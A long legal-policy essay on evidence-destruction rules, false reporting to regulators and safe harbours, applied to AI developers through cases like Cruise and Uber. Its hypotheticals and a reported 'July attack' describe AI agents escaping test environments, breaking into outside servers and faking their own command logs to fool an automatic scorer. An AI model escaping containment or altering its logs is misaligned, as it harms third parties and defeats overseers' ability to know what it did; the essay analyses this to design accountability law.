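An adverse inference is a presumption that missing evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it. A judge who finds damage but no intent cannot invite the jury to draw one, but can still take other significant measures. Joseph's examples include treating certain facts as established, barring that party from arguing a point, and letting the jury hear how the data disappeared. According to *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement* (Allman, 2024), by a retired corporate lawyer who advocated the rule, judges have come to find the last option particularly attractive.

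If a party destroyed records deliberately, its opponent does not have to prove separately that the loss harmed its case. The rules committee reasoned that someone who destroys evidence to keep it from an opponent probably expects that evidence to help the opponent.

A party that deletes records in bad faith can avoid sanctions under Rule 37(e) if the records can be replaced. Suppose OpenAI had deliberately deleted its record of the July commands that Hugging Face rebuilt from an outside sandbox's logs. A court might find that nothing was lost and that the rule did not apply. Joseph points out that judges could still punish such an attempt under other powers, for example if the party had disobeyed an order or given a false answer. The agents' reasoning traces could not have been replaced in this way, because no outsider had a copy.

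Rule 37(e) applies only to electronic records. When physical evidence is lost, some courts give more weight to the harm to the other side than to the reason for the loss. In *Silvestri v. General Motors* (2001), a driver sued the carmaker, but GM never got to examine the car, perhaps because the driver was negligent rather than acting on purpose. The federal appeals court in Virginia upheld the dismissal of his claim because GM could no longer defend itself properly. If the crucial evidence had been a data file, Rule 37(e) would now require proof of intent before a judge could dismiss the case.

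### Why negligence stopped being enough

An earlier version of the rule, from 2006, stopped judges from using the federal rules to punish a party for data lost through the "routine, good-faith operation" of a computer system, except in exceptional circumstances. The law firm Troutman observes in *Spoliation Rule Remains Ambiguous Despite Amendments* that this version did not say how much fault a sanction required. It also restricted only sanctions under the federal rules, so judges could still punish parties under their general authority to control lawsuits.

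US courts disagreed about whether carelessness was enough for an adverse inference, which lets a jury assume that missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. The most influential decision on the stricter side was *Residential Funding v. DeGeorge* (2002). A finance company had failed to retrieve emails from its backup tapes in time for a trial, and the trial judge refused to let the jury hold this against it. The federal appeals court in New York told him to reconsider, because negligence could be enough. It reasoned that nobody knows what the missing evidence would have shown, so the party responsible for its absence should in fairness bear the risk that it was harmful. According to Joseph, five of the federal appeals courts had accepted negligence in at least some circumstances by 2015, while others insisted on bad faith.

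The rules committee sided with the courts that required bad faith, and then required a more specific intent. It first proposed a standard of wilfulness or bad faith. Allman recounts that the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, suggested "intent to deprive" instead during the public consultation. This wording made the reason for a deletion decisive. A company that deliberately deletes old logs to save money has not acted with intent to deprive, even if it knew what it was deleting.

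The committee gave two reasons for no longer letting negligence justify an adverse inference. It pointed out that data lost through carelessness may have favoured either side. It also worried that companies were spending too much on keeping data because they feared severe sanctions for an honest mistake.

To see the strength of the argument about carelessness, suppose developers hold records of 100 incidents, half of which would hurt them in court and half of which would help. If a storage fault destroys five of each kind, a missing record is as likely to have helped the developers as hurt them, so its absence is no evidence against them. If someone deletes records to avoid losing in court, nearly all the missing records will be ones that would have hurt the developers.

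Real carelessness probably falls between these two cases. People tend to look after documents that help them. If staff lose five of the helpful records but ten of the harmful ones, two-thirds of the missing records are harmful, even though nobody planned it. That seems a good reason for a modest adverse inference. The committee's best answer is that a jury might draw a stronger one. Allman quotes an appeals court's remark that an instruction from the judge comes "dressed in the authority of the court", which gives it more weight than a lawyer's argument. The committee's answer is weaker when a regulator draws the inference, because a regulator can decide how much to infer from missing records and give its reasons.

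The more serious objection to the 2015 rule is that it makes the party without the data prove its opponent's intent. The company that lost the records usually also held the evidence of intent, which may have disappeared with them. The committee recognised a similar problem with proving prejudice. Its note says that it may be unfair to make a party prove the importance of data it has never seen, and lets judges decide which side must prove prejudice. The committee gave judges no such flexibility on intent.

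### From accident to intent

Lawyers distinguish several grades of fault between an accident and a deliberate attempt to hide evidence. The table assumes that the developer had a duty to keep the logs and that nothing can replace them.

| Grade | Meaning | Example | Likely result under Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadvertence | A loss despite reasonable care | A disk fails, and so does a backup that engineers had tested | No remedy |
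| Negligence | Less care than a reasonable company would take | Nobody tells the storage team to stop deleting logs | Measures to repair any damage to the opponent's case |
| Recklessness | Knowingly taking an unjustified risk | A manager ignores an engineer's warning that the logs will expire | The same, unless the neglect is bad enough to suggest intent |
| Wilful blindness | Strongly suspecting a fact and deliberately avoiding confirmation | A manager who suspects that the logs show an escape lets them expire unread | Uncertain |
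| Intent to deprive | Aiming to keep the evidence from an opponent | A manager deletes the logs so that a victim cannot use them | Adverse inference, dismissal or judgment by default |

Wilful blindness is the hardest of these to fit into Rule 37(e). In other areas of law, courts treat a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it. But under the rule, a party's purpose matters as well as its knowledge. A manager who lets logs expire unread may want to keep them from a future opponent, or may just want to avoid bad news.

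People rarely write down that they are destroying evidence, so judges infer intent from the circumstances. The law firm Weil lists four things judges consider: whether the party kept some relevant data but not the rest, whether a routine deletion schedule caused the loss, when the loss happened, and how the party behaved once the dispute over it began. Allman adds that the lack of a believable explanation can be powerful evidence of intent.

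AI developers keep so many logs that a selective loss should be especially revealing. If a fault destroys one transcript in 20 at random, the chance that it destroys all three transcripts from the night of a break-in is one in 8,000. The loss could still be accidental, since all three might have been on the same disk, but the developer should be able to show that they were.

A judge can also infer intent from extreme neglect. In *Moody v. CSX Transportation* (2017), a railway lost the data from a train's event recorder, and a federal court in New York inferred intent because it found the employees' failures so "stunningly derelict". In *Skanska v. Bagelheads* (2023), a construction company made no effort to preserve data on employees' phones until at least seven months after it issued a litigation hold. The federal appeals court in Atlanta agreed that bad faith was the only convincing explanation.

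Other judges have been more lenient. Allman describes a 2023 Maryland case in which a drug company's approval of a deletion was "just as likely" to have resulted from inattention, and the court found no intent. The party that lost the data therefore avoids the most severe sanctions when the evidence is evenly balanced.

### Google's chats and OpenAI's erased searches

Automatic deletion and employees' choices both contributed to the loss of chat messages in the Google Play litigation. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, and several other plaintiffs accused Google of running its app store as an illegal monopoly. Google's internal chat service deleted many messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned the history on. When Google told staff to preserve evidence, it left automatic deletion running and let each employee decide which chats to save.

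Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google* collects the arguments and the judge's remarks from the dispute. Google said it had taken reasonable steps, that the rule does not demand perfection, and that the plaintiffs had not explained why the chats would add anything to the vast number of emails, contracts and presentations it had produced. Judge James Donato was unconvinced, noting that Google had left preservation to each employee's discretion and had never monitored what they did.

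In March 2023 Donato found that Google had intended to keep the chats from its opponents. The Northern District of California (2024) described this as a finding that the company had "willfully failed to preserve" relevant business communications. Donato could have ended the case in the plaintiffs' favour, but he did not think lost chats should decide a major antitrust dispute. He instead told the jury that it could infer that the chats were unfavourable to Google. The jury found for Epic in December 2023, though nobody can tell how much the instruction influenced it.

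Automatic deletion did not protect Google, because the company could have turned on chat history for everyone who was supposed to preserve evidence. Leaving the choice to employees also made selective deletion almost inevitable, since those with the most worrying conversations had the most reason to let them disappear. An AI developer would have the same problem if it let each research team decide which agent transcripts to exempt from deletion.

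OpenAI's erasure of data in November 2024 was unusual because its opponents in court had produced the data. OpenAI had given the New York Times and other publishers access to virtual machines on which they could search ChatGPT's training data for their articles. On November 14, its engineers erased the search results stored on one of the machines, according to a letter to the court quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential Evidence*. Karpan (2024) reports in *NYT To OpenAI* that they erased a week's worth of results. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not their names or folder structure, so the publishers could not use the files to show where the company had copied their articles and had to start again.

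The publishers did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the data on purpose. OpenAI blamed a change the publishers had requested to the machine's settings, and denied that any files had been lost.

Rule 37(e) would probably have given the publishers no remedy, because the training data still existed and they could replace the lost results by repeating the searches. That is sensible as far as evidence is concerned, but it leaves out the staff hours and computer time they lost because of the mistake. A judge who wanted OpenAI to pay for those would have had to use some other power.

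### How often courts impose sanctions

The available counts suggest that sanctions have become rarer since 2015, but these counts come from companies that work in litigation and cover few cases. Logikcull, which sells software for managing electronic evidence, looked at 73 decisions from 2016. Judges refused the request for sanctions outright in 56% of them and refused part of it in another 21%. Logikcull reports in *Proving Intent to Deprive Under Rule 37(e)(2)* that courts were imposing sanctions for lost evidence 35% less often. In *E-Discovery Update*, the law firm Farrell Fritz counted 49 federal decisions up to July 2016 and also found a decline.

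Farrell Fritz considers this a success because lawyers seemed to be complying better with their duties. Logikcull sees a significant barrier to severe sanctions. Neither count is enough to settle the question, because companies may be keeping better records, opponents may no longer bother to make weak requests, or judges may be refusing requests they would once have granted. The figures also leave out losses that the other side never discovered, which should worry a regulator most.

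### Destroying records before an investigation begins

Rule 37(e) does not apply to a party that destroys evidence, even deliberately, before it should have expected a lawsuit. Criminal law can apply much earlier. Section 1519 of title 18 of the U.S. Code punishes anyone who knowingly destroys, alters, conceals or falsifies a record with intent to obstruct a federal investigation or the proper administration of any matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison.

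The section also covers acts "in relation to or contemplation of" a federal matter, so no investigation has to exist at the time of the act. The law firm Proskauer explains that Congress deliberately left out any technical requirement to connect the destruction to a pending proceeding. Another firm, McGuireWoods, warns that employees can commit the offence before their company has issued a litigation hold, and that leaving even an immaterial detail out of a log or report can be enough.

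Suppose an engineer finds that an AI agent has taken over an internal server. She deletes the log because she fears that a federal agency will one day ask about it. The agent has harmed no one outside the company, so nobody expects a lawsuit and Rule 37(e) probably does not apply, but the engineer may still have committed a crime.

This offence has serious limits, however, for a regulator trying to find out what happened. Section 1519 does not punish carelessness, and a prosecutor must prove the defendant's intent beyond reasonable doubt. The matter must also be federal, so obstructing a purely Californian inquiry would not count, although federal investigators would often be interested in an attack on another company's computers too.

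### Careless companies in trade cases

The US Department of Commerce investigates whether foreign companies are dumping, which roughly means selling goods in the United States at unfairly low prices. It depends on those companies to provide their sales records, which it cannot subpoena. A company might therefore do better by staying silent than by providing figures that prove dumping. To prevent this, section 1677e of title 19 of the US Code lets Commerce draw an adverse inference against a company that has not cooperated "to the best of its ability".

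The leading explanation of that phrase is Linn's opinion in *Nippon Steel Corporation v. United States* (2003). Nippon Steel used estimated weights of steel for some sales, and during an investigation in 1998 Commerce asked it for a factor to convert them into actual weights. The company replied in December that Commerce did not need the factor. When asked again, it said in January that it could not calculate the factor because nobody ever weighed the steel, but the people answering the questionnaires had never asked the factories. On February 19, 1999, Commerce applied to those sales the highest dumping margin it had calculated, and Nippon Steel supplied the factor three days later.

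The trade court thought this was not enough for an adverse inference, because Commerce had not shown that the company had done more than make a mistake. The federal appeals court reversed that ruling. Judge Linn explained that when information is missing, Commerce must fill the gap with other available facts, whatever the reason for the gap, but may choose facts unfavourable to the company only if the company failed to do the most it could.

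Linn wrote that the law does not demand perfection, but it "does not condone inattentiveness, carelessness, or inadequate record keeping". Commerce has to show that a reasonable and responsible importer would have known it had to keep the information, and that this company failed to keep the required records or to make its best effort to find them. Commerce does not have to prove motive or intent.

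Courts check how Commerce uses this power. In a later case, the department penalised Nippon Steel for failing to cooperate with requests for information about downstream sales, as the Court of International Trade recounted in 2026. In October 2024, the court upheld Nippon Steel's challenge to a partial adverse inference.

An important advantage of the trade rule is that an AI regulator would not have to prove what a developer's managers were thinking, only what records they should have kept and how hard they tried to keep and find them. The rule is less useful for finding out what happened. Commerce can replace a missing figure with a higher one and calculate a duty, but a safety regulator needs to know how an agent got out of its test environment, which it cannot learn from an adverse inference. The regulator might do better to presume that the test environment is unsafe until the developer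 repeats the test with proper records.

### Transcripts that expired on schedule

Suppose an agent escapes from a test on May 1 and breaks into a hospital's network. The developer's servers delete the transcripts on May 31, as they do with all transcripts after 30 days. In August, the hospital traces the attack to the developer.

If nobody at the developer noticed the escape or had reason to expect a lawsuit, Rule 37(e) provides no remedy. Section 1519 does not apply either, because nobody was trying to obstruct an investigation. The relevant intent is that of the people who chose the retention schedule, and they may have chosen it years earlier to save money. Their intent would look more suspect if they had shortened the schedule from a year to 30 days just after another agent escaped.

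The trade standard would depend on whether the developer had to keep the transcripts. If the law had required it to keep them for 12 months, the regulator could draw an adverse inference without investigating anyone's motives. Without such a requirement, the regulator would struggle to show that a reasonable developer would have known it had to keep them. That seems right, because developers would know in advance what they had to keep and could safely delete the rest.

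A legal minimum for record retention would not necessarily make Rule 37(e) apply. The rules committee warned that an independent duty to keep records does not automatically create a duty to keep them for a lawsuit. Joseph thinks a breach could still be useful evidence, especially if the company knew of the duty and normally obeyed it. A statute on AI records should therefore state what the regulator may presume when a required record is missing.

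### Logs that the agent altered

Some of the agents in the July attack faked small parts of their own command records. Suppose an agent had instead rewritten the log so thoroughly that nobody could tell how it had escaped.

Courts can treat employees' intent as their company's own, and Joseph argues that a party should also answer for outsiders under its control who lose its data. Both principles developed for people and organisations, and it is doubtful that a court would extend them to AI agents. Doing so would also be odd, because the court would be looking for an intent to deprive an opponent of evidence in a lawsuit. The July agents seem to have been trying to fool an automatic scorer, and even an agent that meant to deceive its developer would not necessarily have had that intent.

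The relevant intent is that of the people who gave the agent access to its own logs. They would be guilty under section 1519 only if they had wanted the agent to obstruct a federal matter, or had knowingly passed on the false log for that purpose. Rule 37(e) would probably not apply because the agent altered the log before anyone expected a lawsuit.

The trade standard again works better. The developer controlled where the agent's logs went and could have sent a copy to a system that the agent could not change. If the law required tamper-resistant logs and the developer left them where the agent could alter them, the regulator could presume that the missing entries were unfavourable to the developer. A developer cannot foresee everything a new model will do, so if it had done everything it could to protect the logs and the agent still deleted entries, the regulator would have to rely on other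 evidence without that presumption.

### A developer that kept no logs

A developer may decide not to record what its agents do during tests. Its managers may want to save on storage, or they may have realised that logs could later be used against them.

Rule 37(e) does not cover either motive, since a developer cannot lose data that never existed. A company can therefore be sanctioned under the rule for carelessly deleting logs during a lawsuit, but not for deliberately keeping none. Section 1519 has a similar gap, because it punishes falsifying or concealing a record but does not generally require anyone to create one.

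Trade law comes closer to a sensible result. Under Linn's opinion, importers are expected to keep full records of whatever a reasonable importer should anticipate having to produce. Applied to AI, this standard would cover a developer that chose not to log tests of its most capable agents, whatever its reason. But the regulator would have to show that the developer should have known which records to make, and developers could reasonably disagree about whether those included every command, every message between agents or every line of reasoning.

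Sometimes a developer also has a good reason not to keep logs, such as a promise to business customers not to store their conversations. That reason does not apply to its own test runs. For those runs, the law could specify which logs the developer must create and let the regulator treat a decision not to create them like a failure to keep them.

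## Incomplete and misleading reports

A developer can keep every record and still give the regulator a false picture. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into five outside servers, but the developer's report mentions only one. The table shows four ways such an omission could happen.

| Kind of report | What happened | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest early error | The logs that staff had searched so far showed one server | Time-stamped searches, and a prompt correction |
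| Negligent omission | The security team had found all five, but the author of the report never asked them | Messages that reached colleagues but not the author |
| Literally true but misleading account | The developer wrote that it had "confirmed" one server and left out four that it strongly suspected | Internal estimates, and arguments over wording |
| Concealment | Managers knew about all five and cut four from the draft | Earlier drafts, instructions to keep quiet, documents that misdescribe the event |

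The regulator might receive the same sentence in all four cases. Only the developer holds the drafts and messages needed to tell the cases apart, so a duty to preserve incident records should also cover drafts of the report.

### What Cruise told its regulators

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

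Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what the company had told officials about the accident. The firm interviewed 88 people and collected more than 205,000 documents for its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission.

An engineering director told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning, and more than 100 employees had heard about it before Cruise first met officials that day. But its executives were preoccupied with news stories that wrongly blamed the taxi for the first collision. Staff decided to show officials a 45-second video from the taxi's cameras, let it "speak for itself", and discuss the dragging if anyone asked.

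This worked at only one meeting, where city transport, police and fire officials saw the video clearly, had it replayed several times and asked why the taxi had moved with a woman under it.

At the meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, the video kept freezing or going blank. While preparing for the meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel had called the dragging the "biggest issue", but nobody mentioned it there. A Cruise lawyer told a colleague afterwards that the meeting had gone "as well as it could", but that the video had cut out before the taxi started moving again. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video less than three hours later.

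California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that on October 3 Cruise did not disclose the dragging, which the DMV learned about from another agency. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played the full video to the DMV, or tried to, but a forensic review could not establish which version Cruise had shown. Cruise did not give the DMV a copy until October 13. An employee who telephoned the utilities commission followed talking points that left out the dragging. He remembered offering to show the video, but the official he spoke to declared under oath that he had made no such offer.

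The written reports were worse. NHTSA required a report within a day, with updates after 10 and 30 days, and asked for details from before, during and after the crash. Cruise left the first report largely to a paralegal who did not know about the dragging. A lawyer who had attended the NHTSA meeting suggested changes to his draft, but nobody discussed adding the dragging. For the 10-day update, the paralegal asked colleagues for news. One replied that he had none, meaning that he had heard nothing about the victim's condition, and the paralegal told NHTSA there were no updates. Cruise did not disclose that the taxi had dragged her until the 30-day report, which it filed on November 3 after GM had pressed it to do so.

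This case includes several of the kinds of report in the table. Shortly after midnight, Cruise's press team drafted a statement that the taxi had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian. The team did not yet know this was wrong, so it was an honest error. Cruise kept giving reporters this account into the afternoon, after its leaders had learned it was false. The 10-day update looks like negligence. On October 19, Cruise told the utilities commission in writing that the taxi had pulled out of its lane before stopping. This was true but misleading because it left out the dragging, although Cruise also sent the full video.

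### What the review found, and what Cruise later admitted

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. Its best argument was that a company trying to hide the dragging was unlikely to send the full video to one regulator and discuss it with city officials on the same day. But it also found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV failed to notice.

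Quinn Emanuel did not interview any of the officials for its review, and could not interview several contractors who had been at the scene. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that the report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. The argument about the video is convincing on what Cruise planned before the meetings, but less so on what happened afterwards, when a lawyer knew that NHTSA had missed the crucial seconds and Cruise still filed a report that omitted them.

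The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. The utilities commission could have fined the company $1.5 million, according to Fortune (2024), and Cruise offered $75,000. The two settled for $112,500 in June 2024. That September, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports. In November, it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if Cruise kept to the terms of the deal.

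An outside review that a company commissions can be useful without settling the question of intent. Quinn Emanuel published a detailed and often damning chronology, but ten months later its client admitted to something more serious than the firm had found.

Cruise's plan to show officials the video without explaining it would be even riskier with AI. The clip lasted only 45 seconds, but officials could still miss the dragging, which was visible in one of nine camera views. An AI developer that handed over 50,000 agent transcripts and waited for questions could truthfully claim to have disclosed everything, while the regulator might never find the relevant message. The law should require developers to point out the important facts they know, even when those facts are already in the records they supply.

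### Concealment at Uber

Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, became chief security officer of the ride-hailing company Uber in 2015. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating Uber over an earlier data breach, and Sullivan testified to the FTC about how the company encrypted its data. In October 2016, hackers stole the names and licence numbers of about 600,000 drivers and personal details of 57 million customers, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*.

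The *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which Sullivan filed with the U.S. Supreme Court, reprints the opinion in which the federal appeals court in San Francisco described what he did next. He and his colleagues tracked down the hackers, and Uber paid them $100,000. In return, the hackers agreed to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the theft as security research. Nobody told the FTC about the breach, and Sullivan approved new statements to the agency that Uber's data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it was not. In 2017 he falsely told Uber's new chief executive that the hackers had downloaded nothing. The chief executive discovered the truth, fired him and disclosed the breach.

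A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision, which means concealing a felony he knew about. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation. The evidence of intent was much stronger against Sullivan than against Cruise's staff, who had kept quiet in meetings but sent out the video. Sullivan had helped to draft a document that misdescribed the crime and had lied about it to his own chief executive.

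On appeal, Sullivan argued that the jury should have considered whether he personally had a duty to tell the FTC anything. The judges said they did not need to settle that, because Uber admittedly had such a duty and a person who deliberately causes a company to breach its duty can be guilty without having one himself. They also held that the hackers' agreement with Uber could not make the theft legal afterwards.

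The court upheld Sullivan's conviction in March 2025 and refused a rehearing that November. *Ex-Uber Exec Takes Data Breach Conviction To High Court* (Berg, 2026) reports that he then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case because appeals courts disagree about what conduct is criminal. The justices were due to consider his request on June 25, 2026, according to the Supreme Court docket, *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States* (2026).

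An AI developer's head of security could face the same obstruction charge for hiding an incident from a federal agency, even if the law required only the company to report it. But the charge applies only if a federal proceeding is already under way. If Uber had not been under investigation in 2016, prosecutors would have needed a different charge for misleading the FTC.

### Tesla's late crash reports

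In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because it had reported numerous crashes involving its driver assistance and automated driving systems several months or more after they happened. The rules required Tesla to report a crash within one or five days of learning of it, depending on the kind of crash. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA set out to examine the cause and extent of the delays, whether any reports were still missing, and whether those it had received were complete.

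A fault like this could be innocent. The regulator can test the explanation by comparing the late reports with those that arrived on time, because a technical fault should delay reports of minor and embarrassing crashes alike. The regulator can also ask when employees first noticed the problem and how long they took to fix it. NHTSA has some independent evidence, since crashes lead to police reports, insurance claims and complaints from owners. An AI regulator will often have nothing comparable for an incident inside a developer's own systems, so it would need the reporting system's logs.

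### What the law forbids

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids a frontier developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about how it manages that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were also "reasonable under the circumstances".

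A developer has to meet both conditions. In the example of the five servers, the exception would protect the honest early error if the search behind it was reasonable. It would probably not protect the negligent omission, because filing a report without asking the security team is unreasonable even if the author was sincere. A literally true report can still violate the ban, which covers misleading statements as well as false ones.

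The ban applies less clearly to incident reports. The legislature put it in the part of the law on safety frameworks and transparency reports, and the part on incident reports has no equivalent. However, the ban is not limited to particular documents, so it should apply to any claim about catastrophic risk in an incident report. A developer that reports a model's deception has to explain why the incident qualifies, which means making a claim about that risk. A wrong date or number of servers may fall outside the ban. California's attorney general could argue that such details show how well the developer managed the risk, or that a false report doesn't fulfil the duty to report, but a court might disagree.

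The ban also leaves a gap when a developer discovers an error after filing. If the report was reasonable when filed, the exception protects the original statement, and California does not require the developer to amend it. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation and applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she announced that the state's attorney general would be able to sue large developers for failing to file reports or for making false statements. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had originally passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025).

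The EU can impose much larger fines. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, a provider that deliberately or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, the same maximum as for ignoring the request. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion. The clause does not mention incident reports filed without a request, but the same article penalises breaches of the Act's other duties, and a seriously misleading report would arguably breach the duty to report incidents.

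US federal law punishes deliberate falsehoods more severely than careless ones. Section 1001 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter before a federal agency, or to conceal a material fact by a trick or scheme. It would apply to reports under the two proposed federal AI laws, but a prosecutor could not use it against the paralegal who honestly believed there were no updates.

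Criminal law also struggles with true but misleading answers. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a film producer testified in his company's bankruptcy case. A lawyer asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that the company had once had one. That was true, but he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction because the lawyer should have noticed the evasion and asked again. This reasoning makes sense in a courtroom, but a regulator reading an incident report often doesn't know enough to spot what is missing. A civil ban on misleading statements is more useful here because it makes developers responsible for the impression their statements give.

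### A short first notice, then corrections

Strict rules on accuracy could make reports less informative. If a developer risks a penalty for every early mistake, its lawyers will remove anything uncertain, which in the first few days includes most of what matters. The usual answer is to require a short first notice and later supplements, and not to penalise errors that the developer corrects promptly.

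Other areas of law use parts of this approach. The GDPR lets organisations report a data breach in phases. US securities rules require a listed company to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that the attack is material. If the company does not yet know some of the required facts, it must say so in its filing and amend the filing within four business days of learning them. In civil lawsuits, Rule 26(e) requires a party to correct a disclosure once it learns that the disclosure was materially wrong or incomplete, unless the other side has already received the correction in writing or during discovery. An AI law should leave out that exception, because a developer could use it to argue, as Cruise's staff did about the video, that the regulator already had the information.

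Corrections should also have to come before the regulator discovers the error. Similarly, under federal perjury law, most courts protect a witness who takes back a false statement only if the lie has not yet substantially affected the proceeding and is not about to be exposed. Cruise's 30-day report would fail this test, because by then NHTSA had opened an investigation and the DMV had suspended Cruise's permits.

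The AI Incident Reporting Act, in the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, includes most of this. It requires supplements, and its "Good-faith reporting" clause directs the Secretary of Commerce to design the rules so that companies can report promptly even without all the facts. Rep. Moran's office presents this as encouragement to file early and add detail later.

But the clause instructs the Secretary and gives developers no defence if their first report turns out to be wrong. Elsewhere, the bill lists a good-faith effort to comply as one of several factors in setting a penalty, which can reach $2 million for each day of a continuing violation. Congress could offer firmer protection by exempting developers from penalties for an error in a first notice if the statement was reasonable when made and they corrected it within, say, three business days of learning the truth.

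One objection is that developers would file a vague notice, such as "we are investigating unusual agent activity", and then add as little as possible. The bill makes this too easy because it sets no date for the next update and requires only facts already known, so a developer that investigates slowly has little to report. But scheduled updates can also become a formality, as when Cruise's 10-day report repeated its first one.

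A better rule would require a short but specific first notice. In the example of the five servers, the developer could write: "On May 3 we noticed that an agent had left its test environment on May 1. We have confirmed that it entered one outside server and have told the owner. We have searched two of the six relevant logs. We do not know whether earlier tests had the same problem." A security team could write this in a few minutes. The number of servers is wrong, but the regulator can see how much of the search remains and what to ask about next.

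The developer should then have to answer the same questions at fixed intervals, even if nothing has changed, until it has searched the remaining logs or explained why it cannot. A manager should sign each update after asking the engineers and security staff who worked on the incident what they know. At Cruise, the manager could have asked any of more than 100 people. The protection for honest errors should cover only what the developer stated, and only if it made its uncertainty clear, so that a vague notice protects it less than a specific one.

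## What a safe harbour protects against

An accurate incident report may be the best evidence against the developer that wrote it. A victim's lawyer could quote it in court, and a prosecutor could use it to decide whom to question. Legislators who want frank reports therefore often offer a safe harbour, a rule that protects a party from a specific legal consequence if the party meets certain conditions. The term covers at least six kinds of protection, and a developer that has one may still face the legal consequence it most wants to avoid.

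### Six promises

Confidentiality stops outsiders, such as journalists, from obtaining a report through a public-records request. California's SB 53 protects incident reports in this way, but the state can still act on their contents.

A rule against waiver lets a company share privileged documents without losing the privilege. In most federal courts, a company that shows its lawyers' advice to one agency can no longer withhold it from anyone else. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes this risk for companies that share certain information about cyber threats, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*.

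A use restriction bars anyone from using a report against the company that filed it, but lets them prove the same conduct with other evidence. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) gives this protection to companies' reports of cyberattacks.

A reduced penalty leaves the company liable but lowers what it pays. Under the US Sentencing Guidelines, which advise federal judges, a convicted company starts with a culpability score of five. It can remove all five points by promptly reporting its own offence, cooperating fully and accepting responsibility. If nothing else changes the score, a recommended fine of $10 million to $20 million falls to between $500,000 and $2 million.

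Immunity from suit obliges a court to dismiss a claim even if the alleged facts are true, so its scope matters. The 2015 Act gives companies immunity for sharing threat information, but they can still be liable for a harmful attack. The RISE Act of 2025, a Senate bill whose text appears on Congress.wiki, would go much further by giving AI developers conditional immunity for errors their products make.

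A law can treat a company as compliant if it meets another standard, as SB 53 does for developers that choose to follow a designated federal reporting rule. Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a developer that then breaks the federal rule also violates California law. The federal rule does not have to require any report to California, so the state could stop receiving reports directly from these developers.

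### The AI Incident Reporting Act, clause by clause

Subsection (d) of the AI Incident Reporting Act, in the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, combines confidentiality, a rule against waiver and a use restriction.

It gives the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set up procedures to prevent unauthorised disclosure of sensitive information. It also exempts everything a developer submits from the federal Freedom of Information Act and its state and local equivalents. The exemption covers harmless facts as well as secrets, so the public might never learn that an incident had occurred. But another subsection requires the Secretary to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of a report of an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm.

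Under the next clause, submitting information does not waive trade secret protection, attorney-client privilege or the protection for lawyers' work product. A developer could give the Secretary its law firm's analysis of an escape without having to give it to a victim. But the clause only preserves existing privileges. Telling a lawyer a fact does not make the fact privileged, so engineers would still have to testify about what they saw.

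The use restriction has two parts. The first keeps the report out of evidence and discovery in any civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that submitted it. It also covers drafts and other material created "for the sole purpose" of preparing the report. It would not cover an analysis that engineers also used to repair the system.

The second part bars federal, state and local governments from using the submitted information "to regulate, or to bring an enforcement action against" the developer. The bill allows the Secretary to share a report with intelligence or law enforcement agencies, but the same restrictions apply to those agencies.

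Three exceptions follow:

- Agencies may use the information to respond to, reduce or prevent a risk to national security or public safety.
- They may use the report to check and enforce compliance with the Act's own reporting rules.
- Anyone may still be liable for the underlying incident if a claimant or prosecutor can prove it with information "obtained independently of the report".

The safety exception could cover much of what the second part of the use restriction forbids, because most safety regulation aims to prevent a risk to the public. If the Secretary read that a developer's test environment was faulty and warned other developers, the exception would clearly apply. The bill does not settle whether it would also apply if the Secretary ordered that developer to stop testing, which the government would describe as preventing a risk and the developer's lawyers would describe as regulation.

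The exception for compliance is too narrow because it covers the report and the information in it, but not drafts. In the earlier example of concealment, managers deleted four of the five servers listed in a draft. The Secretary could penalise the developer for an incomplete report but, on a literal reading, could not use the earlier draft to show that the omission was deliberate.

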